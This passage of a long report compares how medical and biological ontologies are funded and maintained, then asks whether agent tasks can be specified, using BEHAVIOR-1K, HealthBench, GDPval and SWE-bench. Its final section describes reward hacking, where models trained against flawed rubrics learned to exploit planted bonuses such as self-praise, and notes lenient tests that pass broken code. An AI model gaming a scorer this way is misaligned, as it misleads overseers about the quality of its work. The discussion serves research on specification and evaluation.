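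Volunteer labour is less dependable. SNOMED International's *2017 Annual Report* lists 14 groups through which clinicians could advise on their specialties. Six, including pharmacy and emergency medicine, had no leader. The groups had only recently replaced an older set, which may explain some of the vacancies. But the organisation could not have relied on them to look after every specialty, which fits the view that a large ontology needs paid editors.

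SNOMED International has a small paid staff. Endole's company profile, *International Health Terminology Standards Development Organisation* (the organisation's legal name), lists 49 employees in 2024 and a turnover of £9.83 million, down 5% from the year before. SNOMED CT has well over 7,000 concepts per employee, and not all employees are editors.

None of these figures can directly test the naming account's prediction about costs, because they do not separate spending on names from spending on definitions, and a single editing job often involves both.

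### What governments are paying for

Almost all of SNOMED International's income has come from its members. In 2016, membership fees brought in $9.5 million of its $10.3 million income, while licences for other organisations brought in about $0.3 million. Each country's fee depends on its gross national income, according to SNOMED International's *Membership*, and everyone in a member country can use SNOMED CT without charge.

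Membership grew from 30 at the end of 2017 to 48 at the end of 2023, and is now 54. Poland was a member in 2017, left, and rejoined in 2023. Governments that could spend the money elsewhere evidently think SNOMED CT is worth the subscription.

A government can pay for SNOMED CT without thinking its logic is worth the fee. Names, codes, hierarchy and definitions come in one package, so a government that wants only the codes pays for all four. The growth in membership is good evidence that a shared medical vocabulary is valuable, but it cannot show which part members value.

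A subscription also limits who can use SNOMED CT. Organisations in non-member countries may need a paid licence or an exemption. SNOMED International's *2025 Annual Work Plan* included a discussion paper on making SNOMED CT an open standard, which anyone could copy and distribute freely, and on how that would affect the organisation's business model. If it were free, each government would have less reason to pay, although all of them would still need someone to maintain it.

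### Grants and borrowed curators

The Gene Ontology is already free for anyone to use, including commercially, as long as they credit the source. It therefore has no subscribers, and most of the money for its central team comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

That grant pays for the people who edit the ontology and run its software. Partner databases, which have their own funding, employ the curators who do much of the annotation. The databases for the fruit fly, mouse and yeast have relied mainly on NIH grants, while the protein database UniProt also has European and Swiss support. The Gene Ontology therefore has no single budget from which to calculate a cost per term.

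The Gene Ontology's decisions are more public than SNOMED CT's. Anyone can propose a change on the consortium's page on GitHub, a website for shared software projects, and read the discussion that follows. Editors settle routine requests there and take harder ones to regular calls and consortium meetings. Before retiring a term, they normally announce the plan so that the people who run databases that use it can object.

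This arrangement makes it easy for specialists to contribute, but the ontology's editors do not control most of the curators who apply their decisions. When editors split a term in two, a partner database may have to re-examine hundreds of its annotations at its own expense.

### What it costs to curate a paper

Peter Karp, who led the *E. coli* database EcoCyc, published a rare estimate of curation costs in 2016, after NIH administrators had expressed concern about the expense of such databases. His paper, *How much does curation cost?*, calculated that EcoCyc's curators had cost $219 per article curated over five years.

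Karp compared this with two other costs. It was between 6% and 15% of what a journal typically charged to publish an article with open access. It was also only 0.088% of the estimated cost of the research behind the article, which implies that the research cost about $250,000:

$219 ÷ 0.00088 ≈ $249,000

Karp had an obvious interest in showing that curation was good value, but even if the true cost were five times his estimate, it would still be less than 0.5% of the cost of the research.

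The estimate also gives a rough idea of what the Gene Ontology's experimental annotations would cost to replace. At $219 each, reading the 185,000 or so publications behind them would cost about $40 million, or around $36 for each annotation:

185,000 × $219 ≈ $40.5 million

$40.5 million ÷ 1,135,364 ≈ $36

The match with SNOMED CT's $36 is a coincidence, since that is a yearly cost per concept and this is a one-off cost per fact about a gene. EcoCyc's curators also record things that the Gene Ontology doesn't, and a human gene may take longer to research than a bacterial one. Still, the total is probably in the tens of millions of dollars, spread over more than 20 years and many institutions.

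Curation is cheap compared with research, but somebody has to pay for it every year. Unlike an experiment, which can finish when its grant ends, a database starts to go out of date as soon as its curators stop reading new papers.

### When Harvard lost its grants

Harvard held FlyBase's main NIH grant, which also supported staff at other universities, including Cambridge in England. In May 2025, the US government terminated the grant, along with most of Harvard's other federal research grants, in a wider dispute with the university. Harvard laid off FlyBase staff, and FlyBase asked fly laboratories for money to keep going.

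The dispute was unrelated to FlyBase's quality or how many biologists used it. In September, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully in ending Harvard's grants. But the ruling can't bring back curators who have already taken other jobs, and their replacements may need years to learn the subject as well as they did.

Other partner databases face the same risk because so many have depended on one funder. They were already under pressure to save money. In 2016, the fly, mouse, rat, worm, yeast and zebrafish databases formed the Alliance of Genome Resources with the Gene Ontology Consortium, partly to share software that each had been maintaining separately. Sharing software saves money, but the databases still need people who know the literature on particular subjects, such as ribosomes.

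The Gene Ontology's headline counts are a poor way to detect this kind of damage. Even if every fly curator had stopped work in the spring of 2026, the total number of annotations would still have risen by millions. The number of annotations based on new experiments, broken down by species and year, would be a better guide.

SNOMED International is less vulnerable to a single decision because it has dozens of members. It also had £11.16 million in the bank at the end of 2024, more than a year's turnover, according to Endole. Research grants seldom allow a database to build up such a reserve.

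### One grows while the other shrinks

SNOMED CT is still growing. It had 364,488 active concepts at the end of 2023 and over 378,000 two years later, a rise of nearly 2% a year. But its editors now add fewer concepts than they once did. They added 15,745 for the releases of July 2017 and January 2018, about twice as many as in 2023. They also remodelled 275,725 existing concepts for those two releases, which must have been most of the terminology.

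The Gene Ontology shrank by about 8% in roughly the three years to July 2025, and by another 4% by June 2026.

| | Added | Retired | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology, about three years to July 2025 | 768 | 4,173 | −3,405 |
| Gene Ontology, July 2025 to June 2026 | – | – | −1,643 |
| SNOMED CT, end of 2023 to December 2025 | – | – | about +13,500 |

The Gene Ontology's fall reflects its editors' move from adding terms on request to reviewing whole branches. A curator reading one paper may reasonably ask for a very specific term, but only someone reviewing the whole branch is likely to notice that it overlaps with other terms.

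SNOMED CT's editors have less freedom to remove specific concepts than the Gene Ontology's editors do. A Gene Ontology curator can reread a paper and move an annotation to a better term, but a hospital usually can't ask what a doctor meant by a code entered in 2009. Retiring a SNOMED CT concept therefore leaves old records that still use its code. As a result, both ontologies can be well maintained even while one grows and the other shrinks.

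### The same genes, ten years later

Revisions can also change the results of research that has already been published. Tomczak, Mortensen, Winnenburg and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology and its annotations*. They ran enrichment tests on gene lists from 104 disease analyses, using versions of the Gene Ontology from across a decade. The lists stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the ontology or its annotations.

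Researchers found little consistency between results from early and more recent versions of the Gene Ontology. Two biologists who analysed the same genes, one with an early version and the other with a version from years later, could have reached different conclusions about which processes a disease affects.

The earlier enrichment example shows how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Ten of a term's 100 genes appeared in an experiment's list of 200, which was a highly significant result. Suppose that curators later find that another 100 genes have the same function, and that one of these is in the list, as chance would predict. The term now covers 200 genes and has 11 hits:

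The probability of 11 or more by chance is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, which the correction for 10,000 tests raises to:

5.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 10,000 ≈ 0.057

The result is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, although the list has gained a hit and every annotation is correct. The function has turned out to be more common than biologists knew.

A different result from a newer version is usually better informed, but it isn't necessarily right. Tomczak and colleagues also found that 58% of the annotations for human genes belonged to 16% of the genes. Biologists study some genes far more than others, often because those genes are known to matter in disease. Enrichment tests are therefore more likely to find a theme among well-studied genes than among little-studied ones, and careful curation may not change this.

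Tomczak and colleagues advised researchers to repeat old analyses with the latest version of the ontology. This is good advice for individual researchers, but it means that people who have never edited the ontology do part of the work of maintaining it.

Continuous correction keeps the content useful, but each correction may disrupt users who need stable results. Names and identifiers can stay the same for decades while the conclusions people draw from them change.

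### GALEN: richer logic, few users

The seven conditions suggested earlier need checking against projects that attracted few users. The closest comparison to SNOMED CT is GALEN, a European project to represent medical language formally. Alan Rector led it from Manchester, and later took part in the audit that found SNOMED CT placed the foot in the pelvis. The European Commission funded the main work through two research projects between 1992 and 1999.

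GALEN's developers wrote a relatively small set of basic concepts and rules for combining them, so that software could build more complex concepts as users needed them and nobody had to list every disease and operation in advance. The rules also stated which combinations made sense. For example, they could allow a fracture of a bone but not a fracture of the blood. SNOMED CT's logic has no comparable way to reject definitions that make no sense.

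This richer logic was harder for both people and computers to use. Clinical authors found it difficult to write directly, so the team gave them a simplified notation and had software translate it. General-purpose reasoners could not work out the full ontology's hierarchy until 2009, a decade after the main projects ended, when Yevgeny Kazakov published a new method. He later helped to develop the fast reasoner ELK.

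GALEN had some practical success. French specialists used it to help develop the CCAM, the national list of medical procedures, where it exposed inconsistent wording. Its developers also released the ontology as open source. But hospitals did not adopt it widely for patients' records, and without that use there was little money to pay for permanent editors.

GALEN's lack of long-term funding may help explain its failure, along with the logic that the naming account would blame. No group of governments had committed to paying for it after the research grants ended. American pathologists and the British health service backed SNOMED CT, and from 2003 the US government paid for a licence that let Americans use it free. GALEN might have failed even with simpler logic, and more funding might have kept it going until reasoners could handle the logic it had.

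### Cyc: forty years of funding

Cyc shows that a hand-written ontology needs more than money and time to succeed. Its team began in 1984 at a research consortium of American technology companies and became a separate company, Cycorp, ten years later. Commercial customers and government contracts, many from defence and intelligence agencies, paid for much of the work.

Yuxi Liu's critical history *Cyc* (2025) estimates that the Cyc project cost $200 million for about 30 million statements, or roughly $7 each. At its 2023 rate, SNOMED International would spend $200 million in about 14 years.

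Cyc had users, including the Cleveland Clinic, which used it to help researchers find suitable patients by asking questions in English. But its applications were mostly separate projects in which Cycorp's own staff played a large part, and no wider community came to depend on Cyc as biologists depend on the Gene Ontology. Cycorp released part of Cyc's ontology free as OpenCyc in 2002 and withdrew it in 2017.

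| | GALEN | Cyc |
|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1992–1999 | From 1984 |
| Who paid | European Commission | Technology companies, US government agencies, commercial customers |
| Effort and cost | Two research projects in several countries | About 2,000 person-years and $200 million |
| Outcome | Helped to develop the French list of procedures; little use in patients' records | Some government and commercial applications; no large outside community |

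Cyc had paid editors for decades, and it could handle exceptions that SNOMED CT cannot. But common sense has no boundary, so Cyc's editors could never say what lay outside their scope. Much of the content was private, so most outsiders could not find errors or ask for changes. Many everyday generalisations, such as whether teachers are usually sedentary, are also harder to check than the structure of a protein fibre.

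### What so few cases can show

Cyc had years of funding and paid editors but did not spread, so those two conditions are not sufficient. Neither case proves that any single condition is necessary, because each project lacked several at once and also differed from SNOMED CT in other ways.

It is easier to show that a condition is not necessary, since one success without it is enough. More than 100 countries have used the World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD, to report causes of death, and many also use versions of it for hospital payments. Yet its tenth revision breaks several of Cimino's requirements for a good medical vocabulary. Its codes show where a disease sits in the classification, and it includes catch-all categories such as "other bacterial pneumonia". Codes can also change between revisions, as when pneumococcal pneumonia went from 481 in the ninth to J13 in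 the tenth.

A vocabulary can therefore become very widely used without permanent identifiers or a reasoner. But ICD codes are not easy to compare across revisions, and they lack the finer detail that doctors need in patients' records. This fits the naming account quite well. Governments will adopt an agreed list of categories if they need to count deaths or pay hospitals, even when the list is a poor store of medical knowledge.

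The evidence is thinner for a body of knowledge that people can keep correcting. The two successes had bounded subjects, long-term support and users who could report mistakes. Each of the two disappointments lacked at least one of these. With four cases and seven conditions, many explanations fit equally well. Luck and timing may also have mattered, since a hospital that has recorded ten years of diagnoses in one vocabulary has a strong reason not to switch to a better one.

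Comparing branches within a single ontology would be a fairer test, because they share the same logic, management and funding. For example, researchers could check whether errors lasted longer in the six specialties whose advisory groups had no leader in 2017 than in the other eight. If they did, that would be better evidence for the value of expert users than another comparison between SNOMED CT and Cyc.

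## Whether agent tasks can have a fixed vocabulary and written definitions

Nobody has written an ontology of everything people might ask an agent to do. Three hand-written collections come closest. BEHAVIOR-1K defines household chores for robots in a logical language. O\*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, lists the tasks that make up each occupation. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has criteria for grading a chatbot's replies to questions about health.

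| | BEHAVIOR-1K | O\*NET | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | Laypeople, using an editing tool from a Stanford-led team | Occupational analysts, who draw on surveys of workers | 262 physicians |
| Size | 1,000 activities | Nearly 19,000 tasks in more than 900 occupations | 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations |
| How it states success | A logical condition on how things must stand at the end | It doesn't | Criteria that add or subtract points |
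| Who maintains it | The Stanford-led team | The Department of Labor | OpenAI |

### Cleaning the bottom of an iron

For *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people to rate how much they wanted a robot to do various activities for them. The activities came from surveys of daily life and the how-to website WikiHow. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest. The researchers kept the 909 most wanted activities, added 91 from an earlier benchmark, and paid laypeople to write one definition of each.

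The definitions are in BDDL (BEHAVIOR Domain Definition Language). Each one lists some objects, a starting condition and a goal. BEHAVIOR's documentation explains that the language has no symbols for actions, so a definition states how things should end up and leaves the method to the robot. Here is a complete one, from BEHAVIOR's *clean_the_bottom_of_an_iron-0*, without the numbers that identify each object:

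| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Objects: tarnish, iron, ironing board, emery paper, countertop, newspaper, floor, agent | The things the definition can refer to |
| (covered iron tarnish) | The iron starts out tarnished |
| (toggled_on iron) | It is switched on |
| (ontop iron ironing_board) | It is on the ironing board |
| (ontop ironing_board floor) | The board stands on the floor |
| (ontop emery_paper countertop) | Emery paper, an abrasive, lies on the countertop |
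| (ontop newspaper ironing_board) | A newspaper lies on the ironing board |
| (inroom countertop utility_room) | The countertop is in a utility room |
| (inroom floor utility_room) | So is the floor |
| (ontop agent floor) | The robot stands on that floor |
| Goal: (not (covered iron tarnish)) | At the end, the iron is no longer tarnished |

Some bad results meet this definition. A robot that cleaned the iron but left it switched on, face down on the newspaper, would succeed even if the newspaper caught fire, because the goal covers only the tarnish.

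The definition could also reject a good result. The task is to clean the bottom of the iron, but the goal applies to the whole iron. The simulator scatters tarnish particles at random over an object's surface, and by default it counts the object as covered if more than 50 are present. A robot that left the bottom spotless but missed more than 50 particles on the handle would fail. The definition of baking sugar cookies requires six cooked cookies on the baking sheet, so a robot that moved them to a plate to cool would also fail.

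A better goal for the iron would be easy to write:

¬covered(iron, tarnish) ∧ ¬toggled_on(iron)

BDDL already had the predicate "toggled_on", and the author had used it a few lines earlier. The vocabulary was sufficient, but the author didn't think of this requirement. The qualification problem therefore arose even in a task with eight objects and one goal.

The quality checks were unlikely to catch this problem. Five experienced annotators rated a sample of the definitions on whether the objects were relevant, the starting positions made sense, the goals were relevant and the definition was reasonable. The average ratings were above 4.8 out of 5. The iron definition does well on all four criteria, but nobody asked the annotators to look for a bad result that would meet the goal. The iron definition's goal is still the same as in the 2024 paper.

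### Thirty predicates and 3,000 kinds of object

BDDL gives everyday words exact meanings, which the simulator can check. These are the default rules for some of them:

| Predicate | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Cooked | The food has reached its cooking temperature (74°C for a chicken leg) but never its burning temperature |
| Filled | Liquid takes up more than half of the container |
| Open | A door or drawer has moved more than 5% of the way |
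| Soaked | The object has absorbed at least 50 particles of liquid |

Sharp thresholds gave odd results in the earlier benchmark, where opening a window a crack could complete a task. Li and colleagues responded by giving some predicates a middle ground. If an annotator writes that a glass is "not filled", the software now requires it to be empty, and a glass that is a third full counts as neither "filled" nor "not filled". This resembles the Gene Ontology's work on "part of", where researchers also agreed on a stricter meaning for a loosely defined term.

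The simulator can apply these rules because it has access to every temperature and particle. A robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate them, so the same definition would be harder to check.

BEHAVIOR-1K also provides some evidence on how fast a vocabulary for tasks grows. Li and colleagues list about 30 predicates for 1,000 activities, but the activities needed 2,964 basic kinds of object. The team had to invent 1,426 of these kinds (48%) because WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, had no suitable entry. Most kinds appear in only a few activities. Builders would expect the predicates to recur across tasks, as they do, but new tasks also keep requiring names for new kinds of object, as sceptics would expect.

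The number of predicates is low partly because the team removed activities that BDDL or the simulator couldn't handle. These included reading a book, sweetening food (which requires taste), setting up a nativity scene (which requires finer positioning than BDDL can describe) and asking for a raise. People often ask agents to do tasks that involve other people, and those tasks would probably need many more predicates.

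The team still maintains the collection and runs a yearly competition, which grew from 50 of the tasks in 2025 to 100 in 2026. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective, scored 26%, including partial credit for each part of a goal that a robot achieved, according to BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*. A low score mainly shows how hard it is to control a robot, and is no evidence that the definitions are bad.

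### Naming an editor's work and judging it

One of O\*NET's tasks for editors is to prepare, rewrite and edit copy to make it more readable. O\*NET also rates how relevant, important and frequent each task is. The task description is enough for a database of what people in each occupation do, but an agent would also need to be told how readable the text should be, who will read it, and which of the writer's choices to leave alone.

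OpenAI needed those details when it built *GDPval*, a test of professional work based on O\*NET (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The company used the database to choose 44 occupations in which at least 60% of the work is digital. It then hired professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work and matched each to the O\*NET list. Every task includes a detailed request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work. The tasks would take a professional seven hours on average, and about five people reviewed each one.

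Patwardhan and colleagues still relied on people's judgment rather than a written definition of success. They showed other professionals two or more pieces of work without saying who had made them, and asked which was better. In 2025, these judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and much stronger models have come out since.

A judge comparing outputs can take account of faults that nobody listed in advance. For example, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced had stray black squares. Few people would think to write "no black squares" in a specification for a legal memo, but a judge notices them at once. When the researchers told the model to check how its files looked, the squares disappeared.

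Comparisons are expensive, however. For each model, the researchers collected nine judgements on each of 220 tasks, and a judgement took over an hour on average:

220 × 9 = 1,980 judgements

That is about a year's full-time work for one person, unless the judges saved time by ranking several models at once. An automated judge was much cheaper and agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the professionals themselves.

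A company that wants an agent to write a report also doesn't usually have a professional's version to compare it with, and if it did, it would have little need for the agent's. Even if the agent's report wins the comparison, it may not be good enough to use, since both versions could be poor.

### Points for a reply about a baby's fever

HealthBench does state what a good result contains. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, which are negative for things a reply should avoid. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades each reply against the criteria. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets divided by the highest total possible, so a bad enough reply can score below zero. If the average over all conversations is negative, it is set to zero.

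Here is an invented rubric in the same form. A parent says that a six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C and asks how much paracetamol to give:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a doctor needs to see the baby urgently | +10 |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | +5 |
| Asks about other warning signs, such as trouble breathing | +3 |
| Gives a dose of paracetamol for the parent to use at home | −8 |
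| Uses medical terms without explaining them | −2 |

Suppose that a reply meets all three positive criteria but also gives a dose. Its score is:

(10 + 5 + 3 − 8) ÷ 18 ≈ 56%

A doctor might consider the reply unacceptable because of the dose, but the points let the good advice partly make up for it. A logical rule could state that any reply *r* with this fault fails:

∀r [ gives_dose(r) → ¬acceptable(r) ]

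The points are also open to question. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear reasons for the weights they chose, and that the rubrics aren't formally linked to medical evidence or a medical ontology. GAPS instead generates its criteria from clinical guidelines, which makes each one easier to justify, but only for questions the guidelines cover.

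HealthBench's criteria also show that one task's definition may help little with the next. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used them to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. This required 41,180 criteria. Physicians had written 35,028 of these (85%) for a single conversation each, and the rest came from a small set of shared criteria. The list could be shortened, since some of the conversation-specific criteria must repeat others in different words, but it still looks far more like a collection of separate instructions than a vocabulary.

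### Where physicians disagree

HealthBench's shared criteria are the best test of whether experts apply a written definition the same way, because OpenAI had more than one physician grade the same reply with them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 cases in which physicians, usually two, had judged whether a reply met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

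That sounds like good agreement, but physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would often have agreed by luck. Two people who each said "met" 77% of the time at random would disagree in about 35% of cases:

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.354

The correction used earlier for SNOMED CT's coders then gives:

α ≈ 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.354 ≈ 0.36

This figure is rough because some cases had more than two graders and some criteria were much easier to meet than others. It is close to 0.37, the lowest result for the two SNOMED CT annotators. HealthBench's physicians chose between only two answers, while the annotators chose from about 240,000 codes.

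Clearer criteria might not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas found that when physicians graded replies, the criterion they applied explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement. Removing the seven most unusual graders barely changed the overall disagreement rate. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case, and physicians agreed more often when a reply was clearly good or clearly bad.

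More information might reduce disagreement between physicians a little. When the conversation left out something important or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high. For example, physicians who don't know whether a patient is pregnant may have to guess whether a reply is safe, and they can guess differently. But missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. Uncertainty in medical knowledge itself did not raise the odds of disagreement in this way.

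*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on a scale that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, close to the physicians' agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. A grader's score also depends on which experts it is compared with. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with two separate groups of physicians, one automated grader scored 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other.

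### Software tasks that three people had checked

Programming tasks should be easier to define than medical advice, because a computer can run the result. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives an agent a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. The tests come from the project developers' own fix.

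Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers examined 1,699 of them, three to each task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, the agent had to produce a warning with exactly the right wording, although the bug report didn't mention a warning. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer found a serious problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

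Eighteen months later, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks. This rate doesn't apply to all 500, because OpenAI had picked tasks that were likely to be faulty. Even if the other 362 have no flaws, about 16% of the full set is seriously flawed, although it had been carefully checked.

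The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of fixing the bug. One such test required a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report didn't mention, so an agent could fix the bug properly and still fail because it chose another name. In other tasks, the tests checked for behavior that the task description left out. For example, a single change to a mathematics library had fixed three bugs, and the tests covered all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

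Tests can also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so an agent can break something else without failing. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for half of the 500 tasks. These tests rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had already passed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place, with its score falling from 78.80% to 62.20%.

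Stricter tests can bring back the opposite fault, rejecting correct solutions, when they are written from a single correct answer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove some of their own new tests in 53 tasks because those tests required specific details of the original developers' solution.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) offers more support for formal definitions. It searched for inputs on which an agent's solution behaved differently from the original one, and on that basis rejected 26.8% of the solutions that had passed every test. Some of those might still have been acceptable, since a bug report rarely settles what a program should do with every input. A formal specification eliminated these differences, because a proof covers all possible inputs. Structured requirements in English gave no improvement. The comparison assumed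 the formal specification was correct, so it shows the value of a good specification but not how often people can write one.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2026 because of faulty tests and because models had seen some of the answers during training. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* and runs 484 of its 500 tasks.

### The seven conditions applied to tasks

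The conditions suggested earlier for the success of SNOMED CT and the Gene Ontology hold to different degrees for three kinds of task. The first column covers tasks that someone has deliberately limited, such as simulated chores or bug fixes:

| Condition | Bounded set of tasks | A profession's tasks | Open-ended tasks in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bounded scope | Yes | Partly | No |
| 2. Permanent identifiers | Yes | Yes | Only for ideas that recur |
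| 3. Meaning kept apart from wording | Yes | Partly | Seldom |
| 4. Paid editors | Usually only at the start | Yes, if a government or professional body pays | Nobody obvious to pay |
| 5. A route for change requests | Yes | Yes | Within one organisation |
| 6. Early use by the people who write it | Often not | Often | Yes, but people see only their own tasks |
| 7. An outside fact that can settle disputes | Often | Sometimes | Rarely for the whole task |

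**Bounded scope.** Anyone defining a set of tasks can always limit its scope by leaving work out. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on talking to people, using a company's own software or having a lot of unwritten knowledge. Such work must fill a large part of many professionals' week, so even if a profession has clear limits, its written definitions may cover only some of its work. A general-purpose agent has no such limits, and Cyc had the same problem.

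**Permanent identifiers.** It is easier to number a task than to keep the meaning of "success" fixed. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests, the same task numbers came to refer to stricter requirements. If a language model interprets the definitions, a new model may also read them differently, even if the wording stays the same. *Does the Citation Matter?* avoided this by using GPT-4.1 with HealthBench's original instructions, which is possible only while that model remains available. For open-ended tasks, identifiers would be useful for recurring ideas such as "reliable source", but not for one-off requests.

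A fixed vocabulary can separate meaning from wording by giving each meaning its own identifier. BEHAVIOR-1K identifies an apple by its entry in WordNet, so the fruit cannot be confused with the company. HealthBench's criteria are sentences, and nothing marks two of them as equivalent. A medical rubric could use SNOMED CT's codes for diseases and drugs, but SNOMED CT has no code for "explains the risk clearly". The words that matter most in open-ended tasks, such as "useful" and "convincing", usually have no code either.

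All the projects here paid people to write or check definitions, but mostly for a single campaign. The 93 developers who screened SWE-bench were no longer maintaining it two years later, whereas a curator at the yeast database might stay for 20 years. Benchmarks also have less reason to keep editors, because once models have been trained on the answers, replacing the tasks can make more sense than repairing them. Definitions for real work don't need replacing for that reason, so O\*NET, which has permanent government funding, is a better precedent, although no equivalent sponsor exists for everything people ask of agents.

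**Change requests**

BEHAVIOR's public website lets anyone inspect the objects and activities, and the team holds weekly office hours. Professional bodies already have committees that revise their standards. A company can collect complaints about its own agents, but a complaint to one company won't correct another's definitions. Complaints are only useful if someone acts on them, and the task definition still allows the iron to be left switched on.

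**Early use of a specification by the people who write it.** The laypeople who defined BEHAVIOR-1K's chores did not have to train robots on them. Even early use can mislead. The developers who wrote SWE-bench's tests used them to check a solution they had already chosen, so it didn't matter to them if the tests would reject a different one. Open-ended tasks meet this condition surprisingly well. A manager who asks an agent to book a team dinner, for example, also goes to the dinner and soon finds out what the request left out. But unless someone collects these lessons, the next manager has to learn them again.

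**Outside facts can settle only some disputes about a task.** A simulator can show whether the tarnish is gone, and running a program shows what it does. Neither shows whether the result is what people wanted, so engineers still had to judge whether SWE-bench's tests were fair. In professional work, outcomes may be known late or never. Even a known outcome can mislead, since a patient may recover despite bad advice. HealthBench's physicians had no patient outcomes to consult when they disagreed. A reader of a research report can check that a source exists and contains the claim, but no experiment can determine whether the report is interesting.

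The Gene Ontology's curators faced a similar dispute over "gametogenesis" and gave zoologists and botanists separate terms. Companies could do the same for reports, with one definition for a bank's analysts and another for a newspaper's readers. Each group would have a standard it could apply, but each such split reduces the vocabulary that the groups share.

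## What errors do when a system is trained against the specification

People who look things up in an ontology come across its errors more or less by chance. A doctor who finds septic shock listed as a soft-tissue infection can ignore the mistake, and a biologist's enrichment test can still give the right result with 20 false annotations if they are spread evenly. But training pushes a system toward the errors in its target. In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, receives a score (the reward) for each, and changes so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If a mistaken criterion gives points to a bad output, training makes such outputs more common. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on the written measure of success without doing what its authors wanted.

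### One output in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of an agent's possible outputs score well only because of a mistaken criterion. Someone who takes one output at random gets such a case one time in 100. A set of 200 independent outputs contains at least one with probability:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

This doesn't yet mean that anyone will choose the bad output. Selection picks it for certain only if the mistake lifts its score above that of every honest output in the set. If some honest outputs score higher, the mistake does no harm. If the best honest outputs get the same score and the choice among them is random, the result depends on how common those honest outputs are:

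| Share of outputs that earn the top score honestly | Chance that a top-scoring output is a false one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

The same faulty criterion therefore does far more damage on a hard task, where good work is rare, than on an easy one.

Training repeats this selection thousands of times. Most of the experiments described below used a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which generates a group of answers to one question and compares their scores:

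advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that 15 of 16 answers score 60%, and a faulty criterion raises the last one to 61%. Its advantage is about 3.9. The advantage would be the same if the fault added 30 percentage points instead of one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. Even a trivial error can therefore have a strong effect when the answers are otherwise equally good.

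But training can't reinforce something that never happens. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting errors in the scoring. A language model scored answers against a rubric, and the researchers added a bonus for an irrelevant feature: particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tried each feature on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and one about health.

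The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the rewarded format in health answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time. The model learned features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers.

Errors in the specification could leave a model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the honest judge, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

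### rBio and the Gene Ontology

In 2025, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation, used the Gene Ontology as a training target for rBio, a language model that answers questions about cells. In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model on questions such as whether reducing the activity of the gene *AARS* in a line of liver cancer cells is likely to change the activity of another gene, *ATAD2B*. Experiments can settle such questions but are slow and expensive, so the team also tried "soft verifiers", cheaper sources of reward that are only approximately right.

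They devised three rewards based on the Gene Ontology:

| Reward | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Text overlap | The model's statement about the genes shares words and phrases with the recorded facts |
| Keywords | The statement includes a larger share of the recorded keywords |
| Likelihood | The model gives a higher probability to the text of the recorded facts |

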